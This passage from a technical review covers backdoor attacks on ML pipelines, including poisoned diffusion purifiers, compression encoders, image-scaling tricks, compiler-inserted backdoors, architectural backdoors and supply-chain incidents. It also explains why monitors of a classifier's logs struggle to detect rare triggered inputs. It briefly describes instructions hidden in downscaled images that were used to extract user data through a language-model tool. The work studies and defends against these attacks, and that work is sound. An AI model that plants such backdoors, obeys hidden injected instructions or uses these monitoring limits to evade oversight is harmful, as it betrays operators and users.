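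Adding another check did not reliably help. In a preliminary test, a model that scores picture quality ran before the liveness check. The survival rate fell from 71.3% to 29.8% for the diffuse trigger but rose from 19.8% to 51.3% for the patch. An extra filter cannot by itself let more images through, so something else about the set-up must have changed, and neither figure is strong evidence about quality checks in general.

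Attacks with physical objects were less predictable. A printed trigger that made a compromised detector report a false face had a survival rate above 95%. In attacks meant to misplace landmarks, the landmarks flickered between right and wrong positions, and the researchers did not compute a survival rate. With a compromised extractor and a hand-held trigger, about 70% of attempts survived when both pictures came from the same day, and about 20% when they came from different days. Only ten people took part, but the drop suggests that a change in lighting between enrolment and use can defeat some attacks.

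### When the cleaning model is compromised

Some operators add a stage to remove malicious changes from inputs, mainly as a defense against adversarial inputs. These are images that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them, and they can work even when the classifier has not been compromised.

A diffusion model can act as the cleaner, or purifier. Its makers train it to remove random noise from pictures, and most people know such models as image generators, which start from pure noise. A purifier instead starts from the incoming image *x* and mixes in a limited amount of noise *ε*:

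*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more noise. The noise drowns out the attacker's small changes but leaves the main shapes. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the restored picture. The classifier therefore depends on the purifier just as it would on an encoder.

Training a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, which gives operators a good reason to download one instead. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that took more than two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. The paper's attack, DIFF2, begins with the attacker publishing a doctored purifier. The attacker has no access to the operator's classifier and uses a stand-in to prepare the attack.

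A careful operator will check that ordinary pictures keep their labels and that the purifier removes the perturbations from adversarial inputs, so a doctored purifier has to pass both checks. The table compares it with a sound purifier on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 categories) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). All figures are percentages, and the adversarial inputs come from one standard attack.

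| Images | Triggered images misclassified: sound purifier | Triggered images misclassified: compromised purifier | Clean accuracy: sound | Clean accuracy: compromised | Accuracy on adversarial inputs: sound | Accuracy on adversarial inputs: compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 81.7 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 94.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 51.2 | 51.7 |
| CelebA | 37.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 42.7 | 41.0 |

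An operator who tested the purifier against known attacks would therefore find that it worked. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could also choose which wrong label an image received, succeeding 78.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% when the purifier was sound.

In this version of the attack, the compromised purifier does harm mostly by leaving the trigger in place. The trigger is itself a disturbance that misleads classifiers, and a sound purifier would remove it. Li and colleagues also tried a purifier that turns harmless triggered images into adversarial ones. This version succeeded about as often but reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 80.6%. An operator who had a sound purifier for comparison would probably notice the loss.

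The attack's success depended heavily on the classifier. The success rate stayed near 80% on several classifiers from the same broad family as the attacker's stand-in, but fell to 35.4% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Attempts to make the transformer output a chosen label succeeded no more often than with an uncompromised purifier. When the attacker added a transformer to the stand-ins, the success rate rose to 57.3%, and the rate for chosen labels rose to 36.5%.

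Li and colleagues also studied systems that come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two labels have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then no change to the image smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and *R* is a distance between images. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64. A diffusion model that removes noise before classification makes the labels more consistent and so enlarges *R*.

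Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label with a guarantee that no alteration within a given distance will change it. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, the compromised model scored 59.8% on clean images, close to the sound model's 61.4%, but only 8.7% on triggered images. The theorem still holds, because it applies to the whole system, including the compromised model. It guarantees that small alterations will not change the label, whether or not the label is correct.

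Defences have had mixed results. Classifiers trained on adversarial inputs cut DIFF2's success rate to between 22% and 28%, but they were less accurate on ordinary images, and an attacker who expected this defence regained much of the lost success rate. Li and colleagues also proposed a test of the purifier. They add so much noise to clean images that the purifier has to rebuild them almost from scratch, then check how the classifier labels the results. A sound purifier produces varied images with varied labels, while one with a backdoor for a particular label tends to produce that label too often. In trials with ten sound and ten compromised models, the test separated the two groups clearly when the attacker had a target label and much less clearly otherwise.

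Other detectors for diffusion models target image generators, where the trigger is in the starting noise. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) found that earlier detectors of this kind often failed on complex triggers, while their own was nearly perfect. It may not work as well on purifiers, where the trigger is in the input image.

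### Learned image compression

A camera often compresses a picture before sending it. JPEG does this with fixed rules, but newer systems use trained models. An encoder turns the picture into a short code, and a decoder at the other end reconstructs the picture from the code. Training minimises *R* + λ*D*, where *R* is now the size of the code, *D* is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and λ sets the balance between them.

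Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, modified only the encoder. The receiving operator could therefore get wrong answers even with a sound decoder and classifier. In one test, the downstream model labelled every pixel of a street scene, and the attack aimed to make it label cars as road. The attack relabelled 71.5% of car pixels on average, although the attacker had prepared it against a different downstream model. The reconstructed pictures differed from normal ones by roughly two brightness levels out of 255. A person would still see the car, so comparing the pictures with the labels would reveal the error, but inspecting the pictures alone would not.

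The same encoder could carry four backdoors at once. One increased the size of the code about 35-fold, which any operator who pays for bandwidth would notice, and another ruined the picture. The other two changed street-scene labels without noticeably enlarging the code or degrading the picture.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, raised the share of relabelled car pixels to 99.0%, though the paper's text and table give different downstream models for this figure. They also reduced a face-recognition model's accuracy from 88.8% to 2.8%. They present this as privacy protection, but someone trying to avoid a watch list would want the same effect.

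Ordinary image processing can interfere with these attacks too. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that lossy compression can weaken or remove a trigger in poisoned training images, in which case the model never learns the backdoor. In the 2023 experiments by Yu and colleagues, a slight blur before compression undid much of the attack that ruins pictures. Triggered pictures improved from 3.5 to 20.8 decibels on a standard scale of picture quality, compared with about 31 for normal reconstructions, while ordinary pictures lost about two decibels. A stronger trigger restored the attack almost completely, and the 2024 version withstood blur, noise and JPEG compression much better than the 2023 one. Operators can therefore expect such steps to stop some attacks, but mainly those whose makers did not plan for them.

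## Tampering in preprocessing code, compilers and runtimes

The attacks above used backdoors in the weights of trained encoders, detectors and filters. Machine-learning systems also rely on ordinary programs. In the traffic-sign firm's system, a library opens and resizes each photograph, a compiler translates the encoder and classifier into a program for the car's computer, and a runtime executes that program. An attacker who changes any of these can change the system's labels without altering any weights.

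### The logged picture and the model's picture

Preprocessing programs alter the model's input even when nobody has tampered with them. A JPEG file stores a compressed picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use faster, less exact arithmetic, so two libraries can produce slightly different pixels from the same file. Resizing methods also produce different results, because each has its own rule for combining many pixels into one.

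*SysNoise* (2023) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when they are trained with one set of programs and tested with others. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 76.4% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly when the programs matched. Changing the decoder lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.7 at worst. All the mismatches together, including some in the model's own arithmetic, lowered it by 3.95 points. A very small model built for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points from the worst resizing method alone. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the usual crop to the centre of the picture changed accuracy by between 1.45% and 7.5%, depending on the model.

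If accuracy falls by a point after a software update, the cause is probably a harmless mismatch of this kind. Many of the backdoored encoders described earlier reduce accuracy by less than that.

Resizing also means that a log of the original photographs does not show what the classifier received. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a sheep so that it still showed a sheep at full size but showed a wolf when a program shrank it. Baidu's commercial image service labelled the picture "grey wolf" with 94% confidence, and the method also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent. Someone checking the log would see a sheep labelled as a wolf and would probably blame the classifier, even though it had correctly labelled the picture it received.

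Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to the pixels that resizing ignores. Take one row of pixels, and let β be its original length divided by its new length. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the original pixels inside a window of width σ, and the window moves β pixels at a time. If β is larger than σ, the window skips some pixels completely. In two dimensions, the share of the picture that affects the result is at most about

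(σ/β)².

Suppose the firm's crop of a road sign is 1,120 pixels square and the encoder needs an image 224 pixels square, so β = 5. Nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies single pixels (σ = 1), uses 4% of the crop's pixels. Bilinear scaling with σ = 2 uses at most 16%. An attacker who controls those pixels can determine the scaled image and leave the rest of the crop unchanged. Bilinear scaling was the default in all three machine-learning frameworks that Quiring and colleagues examined.

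This problem has good remedies. Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that cleans exactly the pixels the resizing method will use, and reported that it stops every variant of the attack. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that attacks that replace the whole resized picture are reliably detectable, even when the attacker knows about the detector. An operator can also keep a copy of the resized picture. But not every product has adopted these remedies. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures containing written instructions that become visible only after shrinking. Google's Gemini command-line tool and several other products shrank such pictures before passing them to a language model, and Trail of Bits used the hidden instructions to extract a user's data.

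In all these cases the resizing code worked as its makers intended, but a tampered package could create the same weakness in a system that had avoided it. In a Python program, all imported packages share the same memory, and each can alter the others while the program runs. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz show in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) that one compromised package, even one unrelated to images, could replace a safe resizing method with a vulnerable one while the operator's own code still names the safe one. They counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies in Hugging Face's main library for running models, compared with 14 in a popular library that handles web requests.

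### A backdoor that the compiler adds

Developers usually write a model as a list of mathematical operations in a general framework. A compiler translates this list into machine code for a particular chip, producing several intermediate versions and making the calculation faster. Every app that contains a model ships at least partly compiled code, so most operators depend on a compiler even if they don't run one themselves.

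In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler of this kind, to add a backdoor to the models it compiled. The compiled models gave the attacker's chosen output on every triggered input, and their accuracy on other inputs did not change. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar attack on ordinary software, in which a compiler secretly inserts a backdoor into the programs it translates. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading those programs' source code.

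The attacker needs control of the compiler, or at least of the part that serves one type of chip. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to reach a victim:

- publish a model that is already compiled;
- distribute a compiler as a finished program, or run a compiling service, so that users cannot read the source code;
- contribute code to an honest compiler project, for instance to support a new chip, and hope that the reviewers miss the extra part.

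The paper maps the whole pipeline, from data collection to final output, to explain why existing checks miss this attack. Letters on the map mark 24 places where tampering can enter, and numbers mark 24 points where a defender can look for it. The table lists six of the entry points for which published attacks exist.

| Where the tampering enters | What the attacker changes | What a defender would still find clean |
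|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Training examples or their labels | Architecture and training code |
| Sampling | The order in which examples reach the model during training | The examples themselves |
| Model design | The architecture | Training data |
| Compilation | The program that the compiler produces | Training data, architecture and weights |
| Compiled file | The finished program | Training data, architecture, weights and compiler |
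| Operating system | The model's weights after deployment | Everything the developer tested before release |

An inspection can find only changes made before the stage it examines. If the compiler adds a backdoor, a defender will not find it by searching the training data for poisoned examples or the weights for suspicious patterns, because both existed before the compiler ran and are clean. Retraining the model does not help either, because the same compiler adds the backdoor again when the operator compiles the retrained model.

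Like acceptance tests, tests of the finished system's outputs miss the backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. With the right input, they could in principle catch tampering at any entry point, since the outputs come after all of them. Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess in bits, where *E* bits mean 2^*E* equally likely possibilities for a defender who already knows the trigger's general style. Their image trigger has 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, which is too many to search. Their text trigger has just over 22 bits, or a little more than four million possibilities, which a computer could search. Ordinary test sentences would not reveal it, because it never occurs in Wikipedia. The claim that outside testing cannot find the backdoor is therefore much stronger for images than for text.

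Clifford and colleagues translated the compiled program of one backdoored text model back into a more readable form. Knowing what to look for, they found about 600 extra lines in a 12,000-line function, within a program of tens of thousands of lines. They judge that finding such code is possible for someone who knows the attack precisely, but impractical otherwise.

They considered several new defences, including running the model a second time on a slightly noisy copy of each input and comparing the answers, which roughly doubles the computation. Reading the compiler's source code helps only when the attack is in the source, and automatic code checkers would find nothing wrong because the added code contains no ordinary programming error. They advise operators of safety-critical systems to refuse both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A digital signature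 on a compiled model would not rule out a backdoor, since an honest publisher with a compromised compiler would sign the backdoored version. A Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the work, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, calls for provenance for everything in the chain, even the order of the training data.

### When an honest compiler activates the backdoor

Using a trustworthy compiler removes ImpNet but leaves a subtler problem. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Compilers reorder and merge operations to save time. In an example from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, the original model computes

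((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0,

and the compiler replaces this with 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two are equal in algebra, but their last digits can differ on a computer.

Chen and colleagues compared models before and after compilation, using three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware. The outputs always differed, by at most about one part in a million and sometimes far less, but the labels agreed on all 100 test images in every setting. A sample of 100 images is too small to rule out occasional label changes, since a compiled model that gave a different label to 2% of images would still agree on all 100 about 13% of the time. Even a tiny difference can change the label if an input's two highest scores are close enough, and the gap between them can be as small as the rounding error.

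They then prepared models with a backdoor that depends on this rounding error. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, every triggered input received the attacker's label, while ordinary inputs kept their labels. The result held for six models. Unlike in ImpNet, the attacker writes the weights, but an inspector who tests the model before compiling it will see no misbehaviour. The firm should therefore test the compiled program that will go into the car, although it would still need an input containing the trigger to expose the backdoor.

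Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found inputs that changed label after compilation in 31 of them. They call these inputs natural triggers because nobody had planted them. But the search started from inputs on which the model's two best labels were almost tied, so any small disturbance might change the label. The result does not show that an outsider could use the effect to get a chosen label on an ordinary photograph.

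### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's architecture, or computational graph, specifies which operations the model performs and how they connect. An architectural backdoor is an extra route through this graph that has no effect on ordinary inputs but overrides the normal result when the input contains a trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys the known forms. An attacker can write the route into the model's published code, add it when a tool converts the model from one file format to another, or tamper with the software that some developers use to search for good architectures automatically.

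Such a backdoor can survive complete retraining, because the extra route is part of the architecture and remains even if a developer discards the downloaded weights and trains new ones on trustworthy data. This makes it more durable than the encoder backdoors described earlier, most of which depend on weights that retraining can change. But early versions were crude. According to Clifford and colleagues, one of the first caused errors on 89.1% of triggered images, reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5%, and could not make the model output a label the attacker chose.

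An operator has a better chance of finding this kind of tampering than a backdoor in the weights, because a graph has far fewer parts than a model has weights, and each part has a known function. If the operator has a trustworthy description of the intended architecture, a program can compare it with the received file and list every additional operation. Childress and colleagues recommend this as an easy first check. The comparison works poorly when the attacker has spread the extra logic over many layers that also do useful work, and it cannot help when the description came from the attacker.

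*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a malicious extension to a model runtime that reads and alters a model's internal numbers during training and use. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that the scripts and settings files around a language model can together change its answers without changing its weights.

### What attackers have done so far

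The attacks described so far in this section are researchers' demonstrations. Real-world incidents look different, and the one with the clearest public record involves PyTorch, a framework many developers use to build and run models.

PyTorch's experimental "nightly" version relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own server. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public repository for Python code, and the standard installer gave PyPI priority. PyTorch (2022) reported that people who used this installer to get the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the false package. It contained a program that collected user names, system settings, keys that give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when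 other code explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version was not affected.

PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December. Its developers replaced torchtriton with a package called pytorch-triton, registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the false torchtriton. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). PyTorch's account describes stolen files but mentions no change to any model's predictions, so a record of a classifier's inputs and outputs from that week would have looked normal.

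Model files can do the same kind of harm. A common format called pickle stores instructions for rebuilding a model, and a computer that loads the file runs whatever instructions it contains. Childress and colleagues list malware in models on Hugging Face in February 2024 among the known incidents. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how hubs respond. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, checks pickle files for suspicious contents, and uses scanners from two outside companies. Kaggle, another large hub, has not published evidence of similar scanning, and PyTorch's hub mostly points users to code on GitHub.

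A file's format alone evidently does not guarantee that it is safe to open, although many users believe that newer formats are safe because they describe a model as plain data. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in software advertised as loading such models securely, including in a setting named "safe mode". Each flaw allowed a specially made model file to run any code the attacker wanted. These are ordinary security holes that vendors can fix one by one.

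Gao and colleagues list further cases, including an insider incident at ByteDance and a weakness, reported in 2023, that let people register the abandoned names of legitimate models on Hugging Face. A program that loaded a model by its old name would then have fetched the new owner's file, which could as easily have been a backdoored encoder as malware. Gao and colleagues judge that real attacks on machine-learning frameworks have so far compromised the underlying computer rather than changed the model's behaviour.

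The closest thing to evidence that backdoors are circulating comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face. According to Childress and colleagues, its scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models. The warnings cover all kinds of unsafe and suspicious features. Some are for architectural backdoors, and one of the flagged files controls players in a simulated football game. No public analysis has shown that any of these backdoors can be triggered, so Childress and colleagues treat them as suspected cases. A converter might set off the same warning by leaving an odd but harmless branch in a file. Huang and colleagues did find a working backdoor in an OpenCLIP model, but it apparently arose by accident.

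There is thus good evidence of malware in this supply chain, but no confirmed case in the published record of an attacker using a hidden trigger to change a deployed classifier's decisions. It is hard to know how reassuring that is, because a successful attack could go unnoticed and so unreported. Malware that steals files has to open them and send them somewhere, and ordinary security tools watch for this. Code that changes a label inside a running program does neither, as Gao and colleagues point out. The PyTorch case also suggests that access is not the main obstacle. The false package ran with the user's own permissions, which would often have been enough to alter a resizing routine as well as to copy a key.

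## What a monitor can infer from the classifier's inputs and outputs

An operator whose security tools find nothing still has a record of the classifier's inputs and outputs. The traffic-sign firm whose customer runs the encoder inside delivery vans can store every embedding and label for years. How much the operator can learn about a backdoor from this record depends on how rare triggered embeddings are and how much they differ from ordinary ones.

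### The operator's view

Write the system as

*y* = *c*(*e*(*x*)),

where *x* is the raw input, *e* is the upstream component and *c* is the classifier. The classifier receives *z* = *e*(*x*) and outputs the label *y*. This is the formula from Ji and colleagues with new letters, because *e* can now be any upstream component, including a face detector, a purifier or a resizing routine.

The firm sees the embedding *z* and the label *y*. Its classifier *c* is deterministic, so anyone who has *z* can compute *y* by running *c*. A log of both therefore contains no more evidence than a log of *z* alone. Logging the classifier's scores and confidence adds no evidence either, because they also come from *z*. The outputs of a randomized classifier would also add none, provided the randomness had no connection to *x*.

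Suppose a van with an uncompromised encoder passes a real speed-limit sign and sends the firm an embedding. Another van, with a backdoored encoder, passes a stop sign bearing the trigger and sends exactly the same embedding. The firm's two records are identical, so any rule it applies to them must give both vans the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Real embeddings will rarely match exactly, so in practice detection depends on whether triggered embeddings follow a different pattern from ordinary ones.

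### How far apart the two patterns are

Let *P* be the probability distribution of *z* for ordinary requests and *Q* its distribution for triggered ones. A monitor that judges one embedding at a time amounts to a set *A* of embeddings that set off an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*), the share of ordinary requests in the set, and its detection rate is *Q*(*A*), the share of triggered requests in it. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is

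*d* = the maximum of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets *A*.

The distance *d* is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For distributions over a few regions, *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities in each region. If 70%, 25% and 5% of ordinary embeddings fall in three regions, and 68%, 22% and 10% of triggered ones do, the differences are 2, 3 and 5 points, and *d* is 0.05. An alarm on the last region catches 10% of triggered requests and flags 5% of ordinary ones, and no other choice of regions gives a wider gap between those two rates.

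Since *d* is the widest possible gap,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + *d*,

with an upper limit of 1. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, use this standard bound on a different problem, which is telling whether a picture was among those that trained an image generator. They also show that it is tight. For any *d* there are two distributions for which the best test reaches the bound at every false-alarm rate, so nobody can derive a stricter general limit from *d* alone. A second result in the paper limits how well any monitor can rank requests by suspicion. The chance that it ranks a random triggered request above a random ordinary one is at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. At *d* = 0.05 this is 0.549, barely better than a coin toss.

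Processing can reduce *d* but never increase it. Photographs with a conspicuous trigger may be at distance 1 from ordinary photographs, because no ordinary photograph contains the trigger. A backdoored encoder can map the two sets of photographs to embeddings that are much closer together, so a trigger that is obvious in *x* may be almost undetectable in *z*. The labels can be closer still.

### Ten triggered requests in a million

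Suppose the firm receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 carry the trigger, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms whatever the attacker does. At *d* = 0.05, it can catch at most 6% of the triggered requests, or an average of 0.6 out of 10. At *d* = 0.9, it can catch up to 91%, or about nine.

Those nine are still mixed in with the 10,000 false alarms. If *p* is the share of requests that carry the trigger, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

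*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

About one alarm in 1,100 is genuine in the better case, and one in 17,000 in the worse case. A perfect detection rate would hardly help, since it would add only one more genuine alarm. The firm would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 110,000 for half the alarms to be genuine.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through almost the same numbers for break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a small site with a million log entries a day, of which about 20 came from intruders. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would be right in about two-thirds of its alarms, and one that caught 70% would be right in 58%. The large difference in detection rate therefore had little effect on how often an alarm was right. Axelsson expected that staff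 who kept receiving false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

Most real detectors have been far from that target. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one false alarm per 100 events, with rare exceptions at one per 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report false alarms relative to the number of harmless events, so that readers can see how much work a detector would create. Checking 10,000 alarms at a minute each would take one person about a month. The sign-reading firm would not know how to check an alarm, because it has no photograph to look at.

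A distance of 0.9 can also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose one ordinary request in ten is a speed-limit sign, and triggered embeddings have exactly the same distribution as those of real speed-limit signs. The distance between triggered and ordinary embeddings is then 0.9, because an alarm on every "speed limit" label catches all the triggered requests and only 10% of the ordinary ones. But the monitor can't distinguish triggered requests from real speed-limit signs. To keep false alarms at 1%, it would have to flag a random tenth of the requests labeled "speed limit", and it would catch one triggered request in ten instead of the nine that the bound allows. The firm learns more by comparing embeddings that received the same label, which here gives a distance of zero.

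### Judging the log as a whole

The firm might settle for knowing whether its log contains any triggered requests, without identifying them. Small differences add up over many observations. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if *n* independent samples all come from one of two sources at distance *d*, the distance between the two possible collections is at least 1 − 2exp(−*nd*²/2). With *d* = 0.05 and 3,000 samples, this lower bound is about 0.95, so the two sources are easy to tell apart.

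That would help a firm that received 3,000 requests from one van and knew that either all or none of them carried the trigger. An attacker who uses the trigger ten times in a million requests gives it a much harder problem. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit for sets of training data that applies equally well to a log of *N* independent embeddings. If the log is equally likely to be clean or to contain a share *p* of triggered requests, any test gives the wrong answer with probability of at least

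½ − (*Np*/2) × *d*.

Here *Np* is 10, so at *d* = 0.05 the firm would be wrong at least 25% of the time even if it knew both distributions exactly. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

At *d* = 0.9 the formula gives a negative number and so sets no limit. Whether the firm would notice the triggered embeddings then depends on where they fall. If nine of them fall in a region that receives 1% of ordinary embeddings, they join about 10,000 others. That total varies by about 100 from one log to the next by chance, so nine more would go unnoticed. If they fall in a region that receives one ordinary embedding in a million, the firm finds ten embeddings there instead of the one it expects.

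Statisticians call this the detection of sparse mixtures. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes it as deciding whether data come from a distribution *F* or from the mixture (1 − *ε*)*F* + *εG*, where *ε* is small. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the limit of what any test can detect. The limit depends on how much more likely certain observations are under the mixture than under *F*, especially those that are rare under *F*. The paper also shows that a method called higher criticism reaches this limit under mild conditions. The method counts how many observations are more extreme than each of many cut-offs and compares each count with the number expected under *F*, so it doesn't require knowing *ε* or *G*.

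This is probably the best statistical result for the operator, but the method requires *F*, which the operator has to estimate from past traffic. New cameras, winter weather and software updates all change *F*. A firm looking for ten unusual requests in a million would need a very precise estimate of *F* for the rarest kinds of ordinary request.

### Looking for an unknown backdoor

The bounds so far describe the best possible monitor, which knows how triggered embeddings behave. The firm has at most a good estimate of how ordinary ones behave. Pichler and colleagues treat detection as hypothesis testing, which means deciding from data which of two explanations is true. They ask what a detector can achieve if it knows *P* exactly but knows nothing about *Q* except that it is far from *P*.

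Their main theorem is that if the data can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is a pair of distributions on which the detector does no better than guessing. This is true even when the distance between *P* and *Q* is very nearly 1.

Two distributions can be very far apart and still look alike. Suppose ordinary embeddings are equally likely to take any of an enormous number of values, while triggered ones take only values from a secret thousandth of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. Someone who knew the secret thousandth could catch every triggered request with one false alarm per thousand ordinary requests, but to anyone else both kinds of request would produce a stream of values that had never come up before.

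If the data can take only finitely many values, detection is possible in principle, but the number of samples required grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible values. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for several public datasets, allowing an error rate of 10% and a distance of at least 0.999. Detection requires at least 10 samples for a small table of flower measurements, a billion for a table of census records, and 10^369,904 for a collection of traffic-sign photographs. An embedding of 512 32-bit numbers has about 10^4,932 possible values, so by the same formula the firm would need more than 10^2,400 requests. Extra clean data does not lower the minimum, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of ordinary data. A similar limit applies to judging a single input.

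The theorem covers every possible distribution, including many that no photograph or encoder would produce. Its worst case can also depend on the detector, whereas the cryptographic proofs concern backdoors that no efficient test can find. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a simple detector that checks data along one chosen direction. They built a backdoor that left the data unchanged in that direction, and the detector found nothing in 150 samples even though half were backdoored. A detector that checked another direction might have found it.

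Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular situations, but conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the data or the attack. An operator should therefore ask what assumptions about attacks are built into a monitoring product. They also note that the published results for nearly all defences cover only backdoored models and omit the false-alarm rate on clean ones. Without that rate, an operator cannot do the calculation for a million requests.

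### Attacks that leave unusual embeddings

The obvious reply is that real attackers are often less careful than the theory allows. The poisoned CLIP training images that Huang and colleagues studied stood out so clearly that general-purpose outlier detectors, some of them decades old, found them more reliably than methods designed for backdoors. One of their measures compares how isolated an embedding *q* is with how isolated its neighbours are:

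score(*q*) = the average, over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *q*, of *r*(*q*)/*r*(*o*),

where *r* is the distance from a point to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. An embedding in a crowd of similar ones scores about 1, while one on its own near a crowd scores much higher. With detectors of this kind, four graphics processors could clean a collection of about three million images in 15 minutes.

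The formula doesn't require training data, so an operator could apply it to a log of embeddings. It might well expose a crude compromise, such as a filter that damages every triggered picture in the same strange way. But Huang and colleagues tested the method on training sets in which about one image in 10,000 was poisoned, ten times the share of triggered requests in the firm's log. The attackers in their tests could only add pictures to the data and could not directly control the embeddings. In BadEncoder, by contrast, the attacker modifies the encoder to place the embeddings of triggered images near that of a real example of the target class.

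The pattern that reveals a backdoor may also be in a part of the system that the operator does not record. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, in which developers train a small addition to the text side. In the backdoored versions, the image embeddings of clean and triggered pictures overlapped substantially, because the backdoor worked by shifting the text embeddings. Another set of internal numbers, called meta-tokens, formed tight clusters for the triggered pictures, which a monitor that recorded only image embeddings would have missed.

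Childress and colleagues reach a similar verdict on monitoring for architectural backdoors, calling it "a layer, not a fix". They list low cost and continuous coverage as its strengths, and say its weakness is that it misses attacks when outputs remain plausible.

### What wider access adds

| What the operator has | What the operator can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| *y* alone | Whether the mix of labels has changed noticeably | Whether any particular label is wrong |
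| *z* and *y* | Whether an embedding is unusual, overall or for its label | Whether an ordinary-looking embedding matches what was in front of the camera |
| *x*, *z* and *y* | Whether the label fits the input, in the judgement of a person or an independent model | Whether a wrong label comes from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, and whether the system has a backdoor that nobody has used yet |
| *x*, *z* and *y*, and can query *e* | How *e* responds to altered inputs and to test inputs with known answers | Whether *e* has a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them |

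The firm can do very little with labels alone. If a tenth of its million requests are speed-limit signs, it expects 100,000 such labels, give or take 300, so ten more would not be noticeable.

Adding *x* helps most, because someone can then compare the photograph with the label. This is easy for road signs but much harder for medical scans or loan applications. The comparison also has to use the input as it entered the pipeline, because resizing can turn a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf. Even if every input in the log looks normal and every label fits, that does not prove that the classifier is doing only its own job. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem et al., 2021) shows that an attacker can make a classifier perform an entirely different task through inputs that look ordinary.

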